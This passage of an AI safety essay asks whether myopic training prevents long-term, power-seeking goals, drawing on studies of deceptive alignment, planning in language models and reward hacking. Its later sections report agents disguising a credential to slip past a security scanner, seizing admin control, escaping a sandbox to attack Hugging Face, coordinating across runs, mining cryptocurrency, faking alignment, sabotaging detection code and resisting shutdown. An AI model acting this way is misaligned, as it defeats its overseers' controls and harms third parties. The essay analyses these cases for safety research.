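Hubinger wrote that he cares much more about myopic cognition than myopic training, and that nonmyopic training might well produce a myopic agent. Ngo thought designers could develop myopic thinking, whatever it turns out to be, at least as well with nonmyopic training as with myopic training.

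Hubinger's reason is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. As Hubinger and his coauthor describe it, a deceptive model gives up reward now for reward later, and an agent that cares only about the present step has no reason to do this. For example, a myopic imitator would never give a person a simple plan just to make that person easier to imitate afterwards.

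They also list ways in which an agent with purely short-term desires might still act for the future. In their button problem, pressing adds 1 to the agent's reward in the current episode and subtracts 10 in the next. If the agent in every episode presses, each one after the first gets 1 − 10 = −9. If none presses, each gets 0. An agent that expects its predecessors to have reasoned as it does may conclude that it is 9 better off not pressing, even though its choice cannot change theirs.

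Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect. Suppose that pressing the button instead reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10. An agent that thinks it has more than a 10 per cent chance of being one of those later agents expects to lose more than the 1 it gains. A deceptive model might be similarly unsure whether it is still in training or already in use.

Myopia also doesn't determine what an agent wants. An agent could myopically want not to press the button, and any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. Hubinger and his coauthor think such goals are unlikely to matter in practice, because training could not reach them through gradual improvements. The other two problems require an agent that reasons about its own copies or its place in time. That is a lot to expect of a simple learner, but a much simpler mechanism can produce the same cooperation between past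 and future selves.

### An agent that plays against its past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a discount factor of 0 really makes agents ignore the future. Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the other player is the agent itself one step earlier. The reward at each step depends on the agent's present action and its last one:

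| Last action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. With γ = 0, the agent should ignore the next step's reward and learn to defect, and with a standard learning algorithm it nearly always did.

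The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Although each learner still had a discount factor of 0, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, and frequent selection made this more common. The loop ranked learners by their reward at the last step of the interval, which gave an advantage to those that had cooperated one step earlier.

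Krueger and colleagues found two separate mechanisms that could produce this result. The agents cooperated when the researchers replaced the outer loop with one that maximised total reward over several steps, but not when the new loop counted only one step. Selection over a longer period is therefore enough to make agents trained with γ = 0 act in ways that increase future reward.

The other mechanism can operate without an outer loop. Five agents were trained by Q-learning with γ = 0 and took a random action a tenth of the time, and three of them kept cooperating in about 80 to 90 per cent of steps. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly receives a reward of 0 for cooperating after cooperation and −0.5 for defecting after defection. Cooperating can then look about as good as defecting, although the reward for defecting is 0.5 higher whatever the agent did before. These agents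 learned to cooperate from a skewed sample of experience, whereas the agent in the button problem reaches the same result by reasoning about its predecessors.

This failure depends on the agent being unable to observe its own last action in the test. If it could, it would compare the two rewards within each row of the table and find that defecting is always better. The result is still relevant to real workplaces, where there are many things an agent can't observe.

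Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommendations change what users like and which users stay. In 20 trials, recommenders trained with an outer loop became accurate sooner and changed their users' interests faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy, those trained with the outer loop changed users' interests more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

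The researchers proposed context swapping as a remedy, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer helps a learner survive selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, this usually reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although with ten learners and selection at every step it still reached 20 per cent. Context swapping did not work well on the simulated news site.

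Developers run a loose version of an outer loop whenever they train several models and keep the one that does best in use. Suppose a firm trains twenty office agents with γ = 0 and keeps the ones whose file systems are tidiest after a month. It will tend to keep agents that ask for the administrator password, even though no training step credited the request with the repairs it later made possible.

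Choosing once among twenty agents is far weaker selection than repeatedly copying the winners, and the firm could avoid the effect by choosing agents based on approval instead of results. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma also had no goals in any ordinary sense, since a single adjustable number determined how often each of the standard learners defected. The experiment is good evidence that behaviour whose benefits come later can emerge despite a discount factor of 0, but not that the agent develops goals.

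### Planning in models that predict the next word

Language models are a much larger test of whether short-term training produces planning. The first stage of their training looks myopic, because the model predicts the next token of an existing text and each prediction's score depends only on that token. However, *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) points out that ordinary training also adjusts the computations at earlier tokens to reduce errors on later ones, since later predictions reuse the results of those computations.

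Wu and colleagues describe two ways a model might help its later predictions. In pre-caching, it computes something because it will be useful later, even though it is useless for the present token. When it leaves breadcrumbs, whatever is useful for the present token happens to be useful later too. To tell the two apart, they trained models without letting later errors adjust earlier computations. They call this myopic training as well, although it involves no rewards or actions.

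The first experiment used an invented task that is very hard without preparation, in which the model often has to add up a function of the ten previous inputs. Ordinary models had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the sum was needed. The myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, and a model that always answered zero would have had an error of 1.26.

The result was different for ordinary English text. A small model, GPT-2, reached an error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could use only the current token scored 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier text therefore came from breadcrumbs. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in a family of models of up to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), although those models had already received ordinary training before the comparison.

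In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal features of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features representing "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which it wrote as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time.

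Claude's planning might have come from the further training it had after learning to predict text. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including versions without further training. They measured how a model's internal activity at the end of a first line differed between two rhymes, then added that difference to its activity while it read a new line. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. For example, a line that would have ended in "sing" was worded differently and ended in "golden light".

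Maar and colleagues then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked each model to fill in the missing word. All the models chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words of the line must have been leading up to it. The researchers conclude that models with as few as 1 billion parameters plan in this way. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* is consistent with this, since it found that most preparation in small models barely worsens the present prediction.

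How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on different artificial tasks. On one task, the models' internal activity carried less and less information about tokens further ahead. On another, which is easier to solve by working backwards from the end, it carried a comparatively large amount of information about later tokens, even in models trained only to predict the next token.

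All this supports Ngo, Shah and Demski's point that training a model on the next step can lead it to plan many steps ahead. But planning a rhyme means planning about eight words, and the model carries out the plan by writing them. A model that plans to end a line with "rabbit" could still be myopic in Hubinger's sense, because its goal may concern only its own output.

### Short episodes that teach long-term aims

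Developers may want an agent to optimise for the long term. Carlsmith points out that they can train for this with either long or short episodes, and he thinks both make goals that extend beyond the episode more likely. In his example, developers train a chatbot to be harmless, using episodes that may be single conversations. If a user asks for help with a bomb, they want the model to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. The model might learn from this to refuse certain requests, or it might learn to care about what happens in ten years.

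Myopic training on a supervisor's approval is a clear case of what Carlsmith describes. The better the supervisor is at looking ahead, the more consistently the approval scores favour an agent that acts as if it cared about the long run.

Hubinger has also argued that training could favour long-term goals without any help from the supervisor. Suppose an office agent wants only to move files into folders today, but the supervisor wants them in the right folders. Training would correct the agent. If it also cared about next year's files and understood how training works, it might sort today's files correctly for now to avoid being changed. That would raise its score on the current step, so even one-step training would reinforce the long-term goal.

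This requires an agent that already understands its training, and training might just as easily change the agent to want the right folders. Ngo similarly expected that an agent intelligent enough to understand the details of how its training works would already have largely settled goals.

Carlsmith thinks that short-horizon systems can be quite a bit safer. He imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, and repeatedly asks an AI for the next step. The AI cares only about the reward for its immediate suggestion and can't seize control of that reward. If the person can recognise good steps but can't invent them, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that lead to the money. It therefore plans a year ahead without caring about later outcomes for their own sake. If the person is a poor judge, Carlsmith expects the AI to suggest plans that look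 good but don't work, rather than plans for a takeover.

The example assumes that developers can build an AI that cares only about its immediate reward, but myopic training may fail to produce one. Carlsmith lists this risk among his reasons for remaining pessimistic. His other reasons are that people may be unable to judge the steps in the hardest tasks, that somebody could easily turn a myopic system into a long-term optimiser, and that systems trained directly on long tasks may work better. He still thinks that short-horizon systems could do much of the research needed for safety, such as finding bugs or running brief experiments.

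His argument does support the claim that myopic training makes long-term goals less likely. Ordinary training on long tasks reinforces a long-term goal whenever acting on it raises later reward, even if the supervisor is unaware of this. Under myopic training, the goal has to lead to actions that the supervisor approves at each step, or else arise as a by-product. The difference may be small, though, if the supervisor scores every action by its long-term results.

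### Goals that fit the training but not the new situation

An agent that learns a long-term goal might still be safe if the goal is the right one, but many goals can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded agents for reaching a coin at the end of each level. An agent trained this way may learn to seek the coin or the end of the level, and its behavior looks the same until the coin is moved. When researchers moved the coin, agents ran past it to the end of the level.

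Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the theorems about power to this problem. They assume that an agent learns a goal during training, and that this goal is a random draw from all the goals for which its training behaviour was optimal. The agent then enters a new situation, where it can either shut down or continue to states it has never visited.

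Training does not constrain the rewards of those unvisited states, so shuffling them gives another goal that fits the training. Shutdown happens only once, but the agent can return to some of the other unvisited states repeatedly. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these repeatable states makes carrying on better. If there are n such states, at least n goals favour carrying on for each one that favours shutdown. The share of goals that avoid shutdown is therefore at least n/(n + 1), or 90 per cent for nine states.

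The swap works only if the discounted number of visits to the other state is greater than 1. Suppose the agent can reach a state in three steps and then stay there. The discounted visits add up to γ²/(1 − γ), which is 8.1 when γ = 0.9 but only 0.5 when γ = 0.5. When γ = 0, no state can have a total above 1, so the proof doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the next step.

That exemption depends on the discount factor in the goal the agent has learned, not the one used in training. An agent trained with γ = 0 would not be exempt if it had learned a goal about next year's files. Krakovna and Kramar don't address how likely this is, but their theorem shows what could follow if myopic training failed to produce myopic cognition.

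The paper also states its assumptions that rewards can't be negative and that no state from training can be reached from the new situation, which is a drastic change of surroundings. The weakest assumption is probably that the goal is picked at random, because training doesn't choose evenly among all the goals that fit it. For example, doing what the supervisor would approve of is also a goal that fits the training, and an agent that had learned it would shut down whenever the supervisor would want it to. If training favours goals of that kind even moderately, we can infer little about real agents from the count of n to 1.

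### When reward hacking spreads

Myopic training does not remove cheats that an agent can complete within one step. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) suggests that such cheats could affect much more than the task itself. The researchers taught a language model ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program exit early with a signal that the tests had passed. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models, and it learned to cheat.

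At about the same point in training, the model began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, in about half of its answers its private reasoning showed that it was pretending to be well behaved. When they asked it to work on code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

An agent can write a program that exits early in a single step, so training with γ = 0 would reinforce this behavior as readily as ordinary training does. The agent could then acquire broader bad aims from a series of short-term rewards, without ever being rewarded for a later result. This route is more worrying than the others because it requires neither a far-sighted supervisor nor an agent that understands its training.

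The same study provides strong evidence against this argument. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The cheating alone therefore can't account for most of the wider misbehaviour. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of agent cheats when it isn't supposed to, and designers can influence that lesson without changing the discount factor. Preventing the cheating also reduced the wider misbehaviour, so myopic training can help by discouraging cheats that take several steps to set up.

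How much that would help depends on whether the spread grows with the number of cheats a model learns. If one easy cheat is enough to cause it, removing the elaborate ones will make little difference. The researchers did not vary how far ahead rewards counted in training, so their results can't show whether this matters. A direct test would be to train two models on the same tasks, one with γ = 0 and one in the ordinary way, and compare their wider behaviour after both had learned to cheat within a single step.

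## What has been seen in frontier systems trained on long tasks

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks with many steps, and give the models tools to run programs and reach other computers. Since 2025, developers and outside investigators have described agents that got past access limits, took computing power or declined to stop. These agents can do much more with power than an agent on a sixteen-square board, but nobody designed their training to test the effect of a longer horizon.

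### How developers train agents on long tasks

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) calls reinforcement learning a dominant framework for the training that follows text prediction. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on the agent ROME from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how the team sets up programming tasks. Each task has written instructions, a self-contained computer environment and unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. The agent may edit files, run commands and recover from failures over many turns before it passes or fails.

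OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concerns a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, but doesn't explain how training assigned reward. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published a month later, gives a better indication. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a reward, which OpenAI says reinforced the behaviour. If reaching the original and handing in the copy were separate steps, the reward for handing in the copy also reinforced reaching the original, so the training was nonmyopic.

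In a June 2026 interview, Shah said that developers were running reinforcement learning over periods of a week at most. He expected this to teach models to grab short-term reward, rather than to develop the long-term ambitions that would lead them to seek power.

It is unclear whether any developer trains long-running agents myopically. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report on the Hugging Face incident by the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes that OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the main model. The closest established practice is probably training chatbots on ratings of single responses, which Farquhar and colleagues compared with their own method.

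### A model that kept trying

Earlier OpenAI models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into an access limit, but the long-running model often looked for a way around it. In one test, OpenAI asked it to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only on Slack, an office messaging service. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to post results on a public website. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then posted the results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

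In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a login credential so the scanner would miss it. It stated this purpose to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The scanner blocked certain actions but did not remove the agent's reason for trying them, so the agent still stood to gain from anything that got through. The case resembles the ransomware example of Farquhar and colleagues, in which an agent compresses code to get it past a monitor. In myopic training, a supervisor also judges one action at a time, but getting the stolen solution would not raise the agent's score for disguising the credential. A supervisor who read the model's stated reason could also have marked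 the action down, though one who saw only the commands might not have recognized their purpose.

OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour when OpenAI replayed earlier cases. In one case they missed, the model explored other machines in its owner's part of the network and tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. OpenAI judged this to be low severity and restored limited access.

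### Unauthorised access that earned a reward

One of OpenAI's training cases closely resembles the example of the office agent and the administrator password. The agent had to publish a post on a test website and set its "updated" time to a particular value, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found a way to gain full administrative control of the machine, and used that control to change the time. OpenAI reports that the model received a positive reward in cases like this one, and that such rewards can reinforce the behaviour.

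OpenAI then used other models to search the written reasoning from its training runs. In one run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident, the model probed the surrounding computer systems more often as training went on. The argument for myopic training predicts this increase when a later reward reinforces the actions that gained access. However, the model also became more capable during the run, which could explain the increase because a more capable model finds more openings.

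With a discount factor of 0, the reward for the finished post would not have reinforced the search for administrative control. But since the website offered no legitimate way to set the time, taking control may have been the only way to complete the task. A supervisor would have had to approve of taking control or accept an unfinished task, as in the office example.

Ngo also doubted that agents would discover tampering through random exploration, because basic precautions would keep the training code out of reach. These cases are consistent with the narrow form of that claim. Some models tried to alter the records of their own actions to deceive automatic graders, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the graders' input. Ngo also expected that an agent that tampered would do so knowingly, and the models explicitly described these attempts in their reasoning.

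But the exploration wasn't random, because a language model has already learned a great deal about computers before reinforcement learning begins and can look for ways around obstacles from the start. Ngo thought that myopic training would do little to prevent the intention to tamper. The OpenAI cases suggest that training matters even when the first attempt is deliberate, because rewarding the result makes another attempt more likely.

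### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models and datasets. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An internal research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release, powered roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved.

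Access to another company's systems is power in Turner's sense, and the agents sought it to score well on a test. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. To METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer. They already had a way to work out the test's answers, but expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. They sought access to Hugging Face's systems to look for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

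If METR is right, the attack was closer to tampering with feedback than to ordinary cheating. METR had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, but it relied heavily on AI models to read them and warns that those models made mistakes.

To help the group, some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks. Some also arranged for information to reach the others after their own runs had ended. If training counted rewards only up to the end of each task, as is usual, this episodic myopia did not stop the agents from trying to influence what happened after their own episodes.

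That is weaker evidence of long-term goals than it sounds. The agents that recruited volunteers looked for agents with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. OpenAI also trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes their unauthorised cooperation in training began as a generalisation from this. Cheating may have spread in a similar way, as in Anthropic's 2025 experiment with programming tests.

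### Extra resources and refusal to stop

ROME is the clearest case of an agent taking resources. During its training, Alibaba's security systems detected attempts to reach internal networks and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, they then matched the alert times to episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. They concluded that the agent had diverted computing power from training to mining without being instructed to.

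Money and computing power are useful for many goals, but it isn't clear that either helped ROME earn reward. Unit tests for a program give no reward for mining cryptocurrency. Unless mining somehow improved the results, ordinary training created no incentive for it that myopic training could have removed. The case shows that an agent can take resources during training, but it provides little evidence about why.

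The best recent evidence on shutdown comes from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents at work. It tested seven current models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check whether a request really came from the operator. They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on a set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with developers. The highest failure rate for a single model on a single set was 11.7 per cent.

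Some models kept working even after confirming that the request was genuine. One confirmed a scheduled shutdown, then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. Between 12 and 26 per cent of the non-compliant responses, depending on the set, prioritised the task. Others had a more innocent explanation. On the command-line tasks, 39 per cent described the request as suspicious, and in the developer conversations, 18.5 per cent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

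Discounting shrinks a nearer reward less, so if these models had learned to protect a reward at the end of a task, they might resist more as the end approached. On the first set, non-compliance did rise, from 0.3 per cent early in the recordings to 1.2 per cent late in them. On the command-line tasks, it was highest around the middle, at 4.5 per cent, and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end. One model's early suspicion of the requests explained much of this pattern. Biyani and colleagues did not vary how the models were trained, and a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

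### Why the training horizon is hard to isolate

No known frontier system of similar ability has been trained myopically on similar tasks, so there is nothing to compare these agents with. OpenAI's long-running model differed from the models that gave up in skill as well as persistence, since it was able to find a weakness in its environment within an hour. A less skilled model with the same training horizon might have tried just as hard and failed.

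The tasks matter too. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the discussion. This finding is about how long an agent works when in use, not how far ahead its training counted rewards. A myopically trained agent could also spend days on an impossible task.

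Instructions and software can change the behaviour without further training. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it. Running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and software could cut the rate of attacks more than a hundredfold. The training horizon was the same in both conditions, so it cannot explain the difference.

METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced it. Such an investigation would show the effect of only one kind of training, unless the developer also trained a comparable model in another way.

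### Regulating agents that plan far ahead

Michael Cohen, who led the work on BoMAI, and four coauthors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to restrict such systems before the evidence is complete. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, they argue that an advanced system whose objective is to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to remove humans from the process if they might withhold that reward. They extend the argument to all "long-term planning agents", whether or not reinforcement learning produced them. They propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

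They don't want to rely on testing because they think tests of such capable agents are unlikely to reveal the danger. OpenAI's experience gives this some support, since its tests missed the long-running model's failures. But limited use under close monitoring did reveal them, which OpenAI treats as an argument for gradual release. The two positions differ most over a system capable enough to behave well until monitoring no longer matters, and none of the incidents provides evidence about that case.

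The main objection is the loss of useful capability. OpenAI calls persistence over long periods crucial for solving complex tasks, and its long-running model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such models, but the loss is real, and Ngo saw the same loss in myopic training. Cohen and colleagues limit it by restricting only agents above some level of capability, which leaves regulators to set that level.

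A rule about planning is also harder to enforce than a rule about training, because an inspector can find the discount factor in the training code but not how far ahead the trained agent plans. *Position* (2025) instead proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out on their own, which inspectors could observe without knowing how the agent plans. But if inspectors judged these sequences by length alone, they would treat an agent that spent a week breaking into a network the same as one that spent a week organizing files.
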